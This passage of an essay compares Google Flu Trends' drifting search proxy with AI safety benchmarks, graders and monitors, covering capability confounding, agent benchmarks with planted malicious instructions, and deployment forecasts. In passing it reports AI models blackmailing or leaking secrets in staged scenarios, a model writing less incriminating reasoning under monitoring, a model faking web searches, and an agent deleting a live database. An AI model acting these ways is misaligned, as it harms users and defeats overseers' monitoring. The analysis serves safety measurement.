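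The choice of scoring rule can also affect how closely a safety score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues scored calibration on the same questions in two ways. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so comparing models by their Brier scores is mostly comparing their accuracy.

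Newer studies differ on how strongly safety scores correlate with capability. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of shutdown. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others, and a single alignment score captured 60.2% of the variation. For the 19 models with a published capability index, that score correlated with capability at 0.72. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how readily models acting as agents turn to harmful tools, found a correlation with capability of only about 0.10.

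The two studies used different models, tested different behaviours and measured capability differently. *PropensityBench* took its capability scores from the Arena's public votes, which Ren and colleagues had tested as a measure of alignment. There is probably no single answer to how closely safety follows capability, so each safety score needs its own comparison with capability.

### Removing a shared cause from a correlation

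A correlation between a safety score and capability doesn't by itself show that the score is useless. That also depends on how the score relates to the target, and Ren and colleagues had no separate measure of the target. If one exists, the partial correlation estimates how much of the relation between proxy and target is left once the shared cause is held constant:

$$r_{PT\cdot C} = \frac{r_{PT} - r_{PC}\,r_{TC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PC}^2)(1-r_{TC}^2)}}$$

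The numerator is the observed correlation minus the correlation that the shared cause alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

Take an invented example. A safety benchmark correlates at 0.60 with how safely models later behave, which sounds useful. Capability correlates at 0.80 with the benchmark and at 0.70 with the later behaviour. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.56, and the partial correlation is

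$$\frac{0.60 - 0.56}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.51}} \approx 0.09$$

Among equally capable models, the benchmark barely predicts which will behave safely. But if capability correlated with the later behaviour at only 0.20, the partial correlation would be 0.75, and the benchmark would be a good one even if its own correlation with capability were unchanged.

Adjusting for a shared cause works only as well as the measure of that cause. Suppose capability explains the entire link in the invented example, so that proxy and target correlate at exactly 0.56, but the available capability score correlates at only 0.80 with true capability. The measured score would then correlate at 0.64 with the proxy and 0.56 with the target, and the partial correlation would be 0.32 instead of zero. A safety benchmark can therefore seem to measure something beyond capability just because the capability score is poor.

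### The July 2026 audit

Wang and colleagues applied this kind of adjustment to tests of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They ran four benchmarks, each with its official code, on up to 22 models from nine developers. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify which of 571 records of agents at work are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads and check whether the agent follows them. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks to carry out. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to draw strong conclusions from.

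They measured capability by averaging each model's rescaled scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge. They also collected three outcomes outside the four benchmarks: success on 40 customer-service tasks, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in 100 runs of fictional scenarios, and resistance to 50 forbidden requests under three published jailbreaks.

The benchmarks ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. The correlation between these two scores went from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative. Even with all 18 models, leaving out a single developer could move the correlation to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

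Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks' scoring rules. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can get a high safety score by being bad at the task. This may have helped Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. R-Judge's headline score has a different flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. The headline score correlated with MMLU at +0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only +0.16.

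To adjust for capability, Wang and colleagues converted every score to a rank, subtracted the part that capability rank predicted, and correlated what was left. The first row of the table gives capability's correlation with each outcome, and the other rows give the safety scores' adjusted correlations.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (unadjusted) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
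| R-Judge, harmless records recognised | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models completed more tasks but were, if anything, more likely to commit blackmail or leak secrets. If they really were more likely to do so, a safety score that only tracked capability would have given higher scores to models that behaved worse on the outcome that matters most for safety.

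The negative correlation between capability and avoiding misconduct may not hold, though. When Wang and colleagues extended the panel to 40 models, it shrank from −0.44 to −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to +0.22. The 19 added models alone gave +0.07. There is stronger evidence that capability correlates differently with task success than with avoiding misconduct. On the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the customer-service tasks on the larger panel, so whether the difference holds there is unknown. All of these models also predate GPT-6 Astra.

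Among the adjusted correlations, only AgentHarm's +0.72 with resisting jailbreaks is clearly different from zero. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The result also excludes two models that had no valid AgentHarm score, and if both had scored as very safe, the correlation would fall to +0.46 and its interval would include zero. The other adjusted correlations are too uncertain to interpret. With so few models, the audit could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest but useful one.

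Capability is probably not the only shared cause. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores behaved very differently depending on who made them. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability but safety scores of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Among models from the same developer, capability correlated with better conduct at OpenAI (+0.59) and Anthropic (+0.71) and with worse conduct at Qwen (−0.90) and Mistral (−1.00), though each correlation is based on four to eight models.

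A developer that trains hard against harmful requests will probably raise its models' scores on several safety tests. Those scores would then correlate across the industry even if no score predicted another among a single developer's models, and adjusting for capability would not remove the correlation. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their single alignment score could likewise reflect developers applying similar training to many behaviours.

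### When capability itself makes models safer

The argument against adjusting for capability is that capability may cause safe behaviour. An agent has to be fairly capable to notice that an instruction in an email came from an attacker, or that a command would delete the wrong files. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. If a benchmark registers safety improvements that come from capability, adjusting for capability removes part of what the benchmark was supposed to detect.

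Suppose that capability affects the benchmark only by making models safer, that capability correlates with safe behaviour at 0.70, and that safe behaviour correlates with the benchmark at 0.60. The benchmark is then sound, but by the partial correlation formula, adjusting for capability lowers its correlation with safe behaviour from 0.60 to 0.47. This is a much smaller drop than the fall to 0.09 in the earlier example. Capability would correlate with the benchmark at only 0.42, because it affects the benchmark only through safe behaviour. If a benchmark correlates with capability at 0.80, capability must also affect it in some other way, unless the measure of safe behaviour is so noisy that it hides the true relation. That exception matters for AI models because good measures of safe behaviour are scarce.

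So the objection is a good reason to report both figures, not just the unadjusted one. The unadjusted correlation is useful for predicting how safe the next model will be, provided that capability and safety continue to move together. The flu record shows the danger of relying on that condition. Winter does cause flu to spread more, but a model that relied on winter still missed an outbreak that began in April.

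There is already evidence that safety can change separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. AI researchers are also better placed than Google was in 2008, when its data contained no flu outbreak outside winter. They can check whether a proposed safety signal distinguishes between models that are about equally capable, because safety scores in the blackmail and leaking scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 among the more capable models in Wang and colleagues' larger panel.

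## Relations that change over time

Drift is a change in the relation between a proxy and its target that the measurement did not cause. A proxy that drifts tracked its target for a good reason until something around it changed. Testing a proxy on another winter of data can show that it matched its target by chance, and testing it on an outbreak in April can show that the two share a cause. But a proxy that will drift next year can pass both tests this year.

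A simple model shows how this could happen to flu searches. Let $p$ be the share of people who are ill in a given week, $s$ the number of flu searches per ill person and $h$ the number per healthy person. The number of searches per head is then

$$Q = s\,p + h\,(1-p)$$

Anyone who estimates $p$ from $Q$ has to assume that $s$ and $h$ are still what they were in the training data. In an invented example, 4% of people are ill, each ill person makes 0.5 searches and each healthy person makes 0.01. If the healthy rate rises to 0.03, a formula fitted to the old rates will estimate that 7.9% of people are ill. Because healthy people far outnumber ill ones, a small change in their habits nearly doubles the estimate.

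### The overestimates of 2011 to 2013

Google's revised model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, according to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). The first winter's errors attracted little attention because flu was mild and the errors were small in absolute terms. The largest that winter was 1.13 percentage points, in the week of 1 January 2012, when Google estimated 2.86% and CDC reported 1.74%.

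A year later the errors were several times larger. Copeland and colleagues published the figures for five weeks of that winter, along with the estimates that two alternative models would have given.

| Week beginning | CDC | Google's live model | Same model, retrained on 2003–2012 | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
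| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

Much of the apparent growth in the live model's overshoot, from 30% to 134% in three weeks, is probably a holiday effect in CDC's figures. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014) point out in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* that total doctor visits fell over Christmas, which raised the percentage of visits that were for flu-like illness and so made Google's overshoot look smaller. The number of such visits peaked two weeks after the percentage did. With a rough correction for this, Google's estimate for Christmas week was already at least 80% too high.

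Whether 2011–12 was also a failure depends on how error is measured. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, averaged the squared errors for each season across the country and its regions. The average was 0.545 for 2010–11, 0.353 for 2011–12 and 5.847 for 2012–13, so by this measure only 2012–13 went badly wrong. Lazer and colleagues instead divided each error by the CDC's figure, and found that Google's estimate was already 64.7% too high in the first week of 2012.

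Both calculations are right, but the proportional one is more useful for finding the cause, because a mild season makes any error look small in percentage points. If the overshoot had still been 65% the next winter, Google would have estimated about 7.4% for the week of 13 January instead of 10.56%. So about half of the excess could have been an old problem continuing, and the rest was new. This split is rough because it is based on two weeks, but it suggests that an explanation needs to cover both winters.

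### Heavy news coverage

Copeland and colleagues at Google concluded that repeated news coverage had led worried people to search for flu, which is a rise in $h$ in the formula above. Google had known since 2008 that publicity could affect search volume, and it had a filter that removed sudden jumps. Jumps caused by news usually lasted three to seven days, so Google designed the filter for short spikes, and it did not allow for searches that stayed unusually high for a whole season.

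There is good evidence that news coverage had this effect on Twitter in the same winter. In *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013) compared two ways of tracking flu. One counted all tweets containing flu keywords. The other used classifiers, trained on 11,990 hand-labelled tweets, to count only tweets that reported an infection. The keyword count jumped after a CDC press release on 3 December, again around New Year, when many outlets ran stories about the epidemic, and again in April after a press conference about bird flu in China. The infection count rose slightly or not at all. Over the season, the keyword count correlated with the CDC's figures at 0.75 and the infection count at 0.93.

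That makes Google's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect was on Google, where people have different reasons for typing "flu".

Lazer and colleagues were sceptical because Google's chart of news volume against error, labelled as covering 2004 to 2013, seemed to include news only from 2010 on. That would leave out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, two periods of heavy coverage when the revised model had done relatively well.

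The bird flu part of this objection is weak. Google built the revised model in 2009 with data that included the winter of 2005–06, so its selection method would have tended to drop any query that had jumped with the bird flu news. The autumn of 2009 is a better test, because most of that wave came after the model launched. The pandemic received heavy news coverage, but the model underestimated flu that autumn. News coverage also doesn't explain the overestimate in the mild winter of 2011–12, unless flu was in the news for some other reason.

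### Changes to Google Search

Lazer and colleagues thought that changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches alongside its results. In February 2012, it reported that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone with a cough might now see the word "flu", click on it, and then follow a suggestion to look up treatments. One illness would then produce several flu searches instead of one, so $s$ would rise. Google made these changes to improve its search engine, and any harm to the flu estimates would have been unintended.

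The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began two months after the first change. The second change came late in the first of the two bad winters, which could explain why the overshoot was worse the next winter. A permanent change to the search page should also inflate the estimates by a similar proportion every week. From 6 January 2013 on, after the holidays, the overshoot was fairly steady at 133%, 134% and 123%.

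But there is little direct evidence for this explanation. As it predicts, searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the errors in Google Flu Trends. But healthy people frightened by the news might make the same searches. Google was also changing its search engine constantly, with 86 reported changes in June and July 2012 alone, so an error that began at almost any time would have followed one.

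### The missing refits

A third explanation, which the table above can partly test, is that Google did not keep the model up to date. Over the five weeks, the live model's errors add up to 22.8 percentage points. Retraining the same model on data up to 2012 would have cut this to 12.0, so the lack of retraining accounts for about half of the error.

Elastic Net, a regression method that gives each query its own weight and sets most weights to zero, would have cut it to 5.7. Google's model added all its queries together and weighted only the total. The comparison somewhat favors Elastic Net, since Google tried it after the season, already knowing the correct answer.

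Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) ran a more thorough test in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*. The team included members of Google's flu group and had the original search data. They rebuilt a model of Google's type and refitted it before each season on all the data since 2004. Its average error was 33.1% in 2011–12 and 9.5% in 2012–13. So in their reconstruction, yearly refitting would have prevented the well-known failure of 2012–13 but not the less noticed one of 2011–12.

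This is hard to reconcile with the table, where a retrained model's estimate was still 82% too high in the week of 13 January. The two reconstructions probably used different queries. If so, the outcome of a refit depended heavily on which queries happened to be selected.

Lampos and colleagues also identified the queries that caused the errors of 2011–12. Over 21 weeks of that winter and spring, "rsv" (respiratory syncytial virus, a different infection) supplied 24.5% of the rebuilt model's signal, more than "flu symptoms" at 17.5%. Other winter illnesses therefore contributed heavily to this model's overshoot, which is the shared-cause problem again rather than drift. An Elastic Net model refitted on the same schedule gave no weight to "rsv" and had an average error of 9.8% that winter. However, Google's live model used different queries, so its overshoot may not have had the same cause.

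The public evidence is not enough to show which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. The weekly volume of each query in the live model would help a lot to distinguish them. Searches driven by news should fade when the coverage does, while searches driven by a new feature should jump on its launch date and stay high. Google had these figures but did not publish them. Even the estimates it did publish were unreliable as evidence. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's results for earlier years actually contained the 2008 model's.

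### The repaired model

Copeland and colleagues report that Google did more than retrain Flu Trends when it repaired the model in 2013. It also switched to Elastic Net and used a separate measure of flu news to reduce the influence of certain queries when coverage was heavy.

The new model overestimated flu in 23 of the 31 weeks that Lazer and colleagues checked in 2013–14, and its peak was about 30% too high. Martin and colleagues found the peak only 9.1% too high, but they compared Google's highest estimate with CDC's highest figure, which came a week earlier. Comparing the two sources in the same week would usually give a larger gap, which may be why the two figures differ. By either account, the model had improved. It was within 10% of CDC's figure in 8 of the 14 weeks when flu was above its baseline level, while the old model was that close in only 2 of 29 such weeks.

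That doesn't show that Google had found the cause. In the weeks for which Lazer and colleagues had estimates from both models, the new ones were 12.4% lower on average and correlated with the old ones at 0.962. They therefore left open whether the new model tracked flu better or just gave lower numbers. Kandula and Shaman put the new model's mean squared error for 2013–14 at 0.290, about the same as the old model's 0.274 in 2009–10, so the old model might have become accurate again without a repair. The news adjustment could also make the model underestimate flu in a severe outbreak that dominates the news, because it discounts searches during heavy coverage.

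### Drift between generations of AI models

The formula for flu searches also applies to a grader, a language model that evaluates other models' answers. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and $h$ the share of harmless answers that it flags. When developers replace the grader with a better model, $s$ and $h$ change.

In a hypothetical test where 1% of answers are harmful, a grader that flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest would measure a harm rate of 2.9%. If a better grader replaced it the next year and wrongly flagged only a quarter as many answers, the measured rate would be 1.4%. Anyone comparing the two years' scores would think that harmful answers had halved, even though the models had not changed. This effect is largest when harm is rare, as it usually is in safety tests. Developers can easily fix this by running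 both graders on the same stored answers.

Changes in how developers train models are harder to deal with because they can alter what the models write. GPT-6 Astra is a documented case from 2026. On the same coding tasks, OpenAI's check of written reasoning flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, but Astra was also less likely to write anything incriminating.

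If false flags are rare enough to ignore, the number of flags is the number of tasks times $s\,p$. The flags fell to 47% of their previous level. Misconduct may have fallen by 53% while the check worked as well as before, or it may not have fallen at all while the check caught 47% of what it used to catch, say 42% of cases instead of 90%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the flag counts. The change in Astra's reasoning is drift if it was a side effect of training for something else, and adaptation if it happened because the reasoning was monitored or rewarded.

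A test can also become uninformative when models reach the end of its scale. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can't measure any further gain in the ability to attack software. Safety tests have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Astra never attacked the decoy in OpenAI's staged scenario, so that test can't show whether a later model is safer. If a model makes no attacks in 300 runs, the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so two models could both score zero while one was many times more dangerous.

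Finally, people may start using a model for something new. A test made up of ten-minute tasks may predict behaviour well until customers leave the model running for days. An apparent example is the long-running model that OpenAI had to pause internally after it misbehaved in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. Flu researchers have met this kind of change too. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro et al., 2026) gives the example of searches for "loss of smell", which lost predictive value as a signal for COVID-19 as public perception and testing practices changed.

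### When to refit

Refitting costs money, and a model refitted too often on too little data will follow noise. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, treat the timing as an investment decision with three options. The owner of a model can retain it unchanged, recalibrate it (collect a small sample of true values and use them to correct its output), or refit it from scratch. They score each option by

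$$U = -E(\text{MSE}) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\sigma_P^2 - \frac{\theta}{2}\,\sigma_\mu^2$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of whatever quantity the owner wants to estimate with the model's help. The term $\sigma_P^2$ is the part of the uncertainty about that error that comes from random sampling, and $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the part that comes from not knowing how far the model has decayed. The constants $\lambda$ and $\theta$ express how much the owner dislikes each. To predict the errors, the owner checks the model against true values at regular intervals and extends the trend.

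Refitting the model removes uncertainty about how far it has decayed, but spends money that could have bought more data. Recalibration is cheaper, but nobody knows beforehand how well the correction will work. A refit is more attractive to an owner who strongly dislikes uncertainty about decay.

Hoffman and colleagues tested the method on electricity prices in New South Wales. They knew when the relation had changed because the state joined its grid to a neighbour's in 1997. The old model's error rose from 0.186 to 0.903. Before the merger, the method recommended recalibrating the model, and afterwards it recommended refitting it. Over the following month, refitting had the lowest error, at 0.08, compared with 0.73 for recalibrating and 1.37 for doing nothing.

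Hoffman and colleagues applied the method to Google Flu Trends as of three dates, using only the data available at each. In 2008, nearly all combinations of $\lambda$ and $\theta$ led to keeping the model. In 2009, they were evenly split between recalibrating and refitting, and by 2011 almost all led to refitting. They conclude that Google should have refitted the model around 2008 or 2009, and definitely before 2011.

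The general point is sound, but the dates are less reliable. Google did replace the model in September 2009, in line with the advice. The checks behind the 2011 verdict cover the time before and after that replacement, so what looks like one model ageing is partly the effect of switching models. The method also assumes that a refitted model will be about as accurate as the original was when new. In the reconstruction by Lampos and colleagues, the average error of a freshly refitted model ranged from 9.5% to 33.1%, depending on the season.

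Recalibration would have been enough in 2012–13. Martin and colleagues found that CDC's figure changed from week to week by a nearly constant fraction of the change in Google's estimate. With $T_t$ for CDC's figure in week $t$ and $G_t$ for Google's estimate,

$$\frac{T_t - T_{t-1}}{T_{t-1}} = c\,\frac{G_t - G_{t-1}}{G_{t-1}}$$

and $c$ was about 0.65. Applied to last week's CDC figure, this formula gives a peak 2.2% below CDC's for 2012–13, where Google's own was 74% above. Data from before that season give almost the same $c$, 0.66, so Google could have made the correction in time. It also didn't need to know what had gone wrong. Only the percentage change in Google's estimate enters the formula, so anything that inflates all the estimates by the same proportion cancels out.

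Researchers must also choose how much past data to train on. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model with constantly updated weights. Adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the model's error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period. The search terms may need updating less often than their weights. Mesquita and colleagues picked nine terms by their behaviour in the 2009 pandemic, re-estimated the weights on later data, and tested them on flu seasons up to 2019. The terms explained 90% to 97% of the variation in flu cases, while random sets of nine terms averaged 56% to 81%.

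AI developers can recalibrate too, but it is harder for them because a safety signal is likely to shift abruptly when a new model comes out. A trend fitted to checks on earlier models is therefore a poor guide to the new one. Checking the signal again on each new model would be safer.

True values are also harder to get for AI safety metrics than for flu, where the CDC supplied one every week. A developer needs about 100 confirmed cases of misconduct to measure the share that a monitor catches, to within 10 percentage points. If a model misbehaves in one task out of a thousand, people would have to review about 100,000 tasks to find that many cases, and they would have to recognise misconduct that the monitor missed. Developers can plant known examples instead, but then they are assuming that the monitor catches real misconduct as often as planted misconduct.

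## What the score is supposed to measure

Correcting a proxy for drift requires true values of the target, so someone must first decide what the target is. Google Flu Trends could have targeted infections, illness, or doctor visits, which differ because not everyone who catches influenza falls ill or sees a doctor. Google used searches for symptoms to predict doctor visits, but people who read its estimates mostly wanted to know about flu.

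Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users think it measures. The same score can be a valid measure of doctor visits but a poor measure of infections.

### Infection, illness and doctor visits

*Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared Google's estimates with two CDC series over 166 weeks, from the 2003–04 flu season to 2007–08. One was the usual measure, the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness (ILI). The other was the share of specimens that tested positive for influenza virus at about 140 laboratories.

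Google's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with doctor visits but only 0.72 with laboratory-confirmed flu. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two series have in common, so the estimates shared 88% of their variation with doctor visits and about half with laboratory-confirmed flu.

Much of that loss came from the official figure, ILI, which itself correlated with the laboratory results at only 0.85 because many other infections cause a fever and a cough. In earlier studies that Ortiz and colleagues cite, the share of ILI patients who tested positive during flu season ranged from 20% to 70%. If Google's estimates were linked to the virus only through doctor visits, the expected correlation would be 0.94 × 0.85, or 0.80.

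Nine outlying weeks, seven of them in November and December 2003, explain why the real figure was lower still. Without them, it rises to 0.82. Flu came early and was severe that winter, and the deaths of many children drew heavy news coverage. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that this changed what people searched for, who went to the doctor and whom doctors tested.

The laboratory results aren't a perfect standard either. They cover only the specimens doctors chose to send in, and they measure the share that tested positive, not the number of people infected. The best target depends on the decision. To plan its staffing, a clinic needs to know how many coughing patients will arrive, whatever virus they have, while an official distributing flu vaccine needs to know about influenza specifically.

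### Correlation and the size of the error

Even with the target settled, correlation is a poor measure of success. Olson and colleagues fitted straight lines relating Google's estimates to the CDC's figures and reported $R^2$, which is the share of variation the line accounts for and, with one predictor, the square of the correlation. For the 2012–13 season, the national $R^2$ was 0.90, although Google's estimate of excess illness was 268% of the official figure. For the early wave of 2009, $R^2$ was 0.91, although the original model missed that wave.

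The slope of the line reveals the problem. It gives the change in Google's estimate that went with a change of one percentage point in the official figure:

$$b = r\,\frac{s_G}{s_T}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, and $s_G$ and $s_T$ are the standard deviations of Google's estimates and of the official figures. Ideally the slope is 1. In 2012–13 it was 1.91 nationally and 2.63 in New York City. During New York City's spring 2009 wave it was 0.05, so when the official figure rose by ten points, Google's estimate rose by half a point. $R^2$ was still 0.78, because the estimates moved at roughly the right times.

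A slope of 1 isn't enough, because a proxy that always reads three points too high has a slope of 1 as well. The mean squared error includes everything:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{G}-\bar{T})^2 + (s_G - s_T)^2 + 2\,s_G\,s_T\,(1-r)$$

A proxy's error has three parts, which are the errors in the average level, in the size of the swings, and in their timing and shape. Correlation affects only the last part, so a proxy with a perfect correlation can still be wrong by any amount.

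The pandemic figures from Cook and colleagues show that correlation and error can diverge widely. The original model's correlation with CDC's figures was about 0.91 both before and during the pandemic, while its typical error (the square root of the MSE) tripled from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Its typical error was smaller in the first wave than in the second (0.8 points versus 2.3), even though its correlation was much lower (0.29 versus 0.916).

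Olson and colleagues found a much higher correlation for the first wave, about 0.95, but they used different weeks. Cook and colleagues started four weeks earlier and left out two weeks because of heavy news coverage, one of which was the week CDC's figure peaked.

Dropping the highest values lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation stays the same, because there is less variation for the proxy to track. But this alone would lower the correlation from 0.95 to 0.29 only if the spread of CDC's figures had shrunk about tenfold, which is implausible. The extra weeks in April probably explain the rest of the drop. The ordinary flu season was ending then, and if the model's estimates were still tracking it at about the usual slope, adding those weeks combined two different relations in one correlation.

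Combining seasons similarly complicates the comparison between fitting and live use. National $R^2$ fell from 0.91 in the weeks used for fitting to 0.64 in later weeks for the original model, and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the revised one. The revised model's drop most likely reflects a change in slope between seasons rather than ordinary overfitting, because $R^2$ within each of its four live seasons was between 0.88 and 0.98. No single line fits both the autumn of 2009, when Google's estimates were too low, and the winter of 2012–13, when they were far too high.

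### Substitutes for an official figure

These errors are known only because the CDC published a figure every week. AI safety has no equivalent, so researchers have to make do with incident records, deployment logs, models with a known flaw and human judgement.

Incident records are the most public of these. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of reported incidents depends on how often a system causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. If reports double, any of the three could be the reason. Self-driving cars are a rare exception, because companies testing them in California must report collisions, and the state also has records of miles driven. The AI Incident Database, which relies on the media, had only 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten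 years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days, compared with less than two weeks for the CDC's figure.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collected 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents. Somebody was harmed in 38% of them, but that number mostly reflects where the records came from. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and of failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share with harm would fall even if agents were no safer.

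Incident records are more useful for finding what a test leaves out. The registry lists 92 failures in which nobody attacked the agent, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, the benchmark of planted instructions, involve an attacker, so even a perfect score on it would not measure how often an agent fails without one.

Some harms hardly ever become incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence builds slowly and rarely produces an event anyone could report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news-based databases probably under-record scheming by AI models, because the press favours cases with a human story or a measurable harm.

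Deployment logs are the closest equivalent to the CDC data used to check Google Flu Trends. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's logs to check its forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave. To make the forecasts, the researchers took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often automated graders found each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

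Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Google's original flu model had a similar correlation, and in both cases the figure doesn't measure how large the errors were. Most forecasts were wrong by a factor of up to two to five. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. They had also expected to beat a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They didn't overall, but they did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

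The logs are also an imperfect standard of truth. A grader that misses half of all deception can miss half in both the simulated and the real conversations, and the forecast will then look accurate. The main comparison left out business customers, OpenAI's coding tool and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models, so it has little bearing on agents. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. Outsiders also don't have the logs. When Williams and colleagues replaced them with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

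Researchers can also give a model a known flaw and check whether the benchmark detects it. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) included three "abliterated" models, modified so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Two of the three stayed among the four least safe of 13 models however the researchers combined questions and scoring methods. That is reassuring, but a model that has stopped refusing is about the easiest unsafe model to detect. A benchmark could pass this check and still miss a model that misbehaves only occasionally, or only when it expects nobody to notice. A deliberately added flaw also may not resemble one that arises by accident in training.

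Human judgement is the usual fallback, and most automated graders are meant to imitate it. For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a small test of how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental health problems, and checked their automated grader against an expert. The two agreed exactly on 77% of 30 answers, and disagreed mostly when the expert read a meaning beyond the explicit wording. With so few answers, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

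The choice of experts matters, though. Yu and colleagues note that demographic groups can differ systematically in how harmful they find the same scenario, and averaging their ratings hides the disagreement. People can also judge only what they see, so a reviewer who reads a well-written false report from an agent may rate it highly.

### Agreement between tests

When researchers have no true value to compare a test against, they can still check whether tests relate to one another as they should. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to do this in 1959. Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same property, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between tests of different properties. For example, two measures of flu should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a measure of strep throat.

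Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied this to five popular benchmarks of harmful answers. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, so they ought to measure much the same thing. The researchers separated each benchmark into its questions and its scoring method, which includes the judge model and its instructions. They paired every set of questions with every scoring method, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 models, four small open ones and nine modified ones. Each model answered each question once, and all five methods scored the same answers, so differences between the methods' scores can't come from the models.

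One benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, has a scoring method that marked about 97% of answers to its questions unsafe. Other methods marked the same answers unsafe 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the time. ForbiddenQuestions counts nearly anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while the strictest method, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details. Both methods measure something reasonable, but they measure different properties.

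Changing the scoring method generally shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the questions did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when the scoring method changed and 0.099 when the questions changed. The pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models within each category of harm. The convergent figure in the table is the average rank correlation between benchmarks for the same harm. The discriminant figure is the average rank correlation between that harm and the others within one benchmark. A category passes if the convergent figure is higher.

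| Category of harm | Convergent | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
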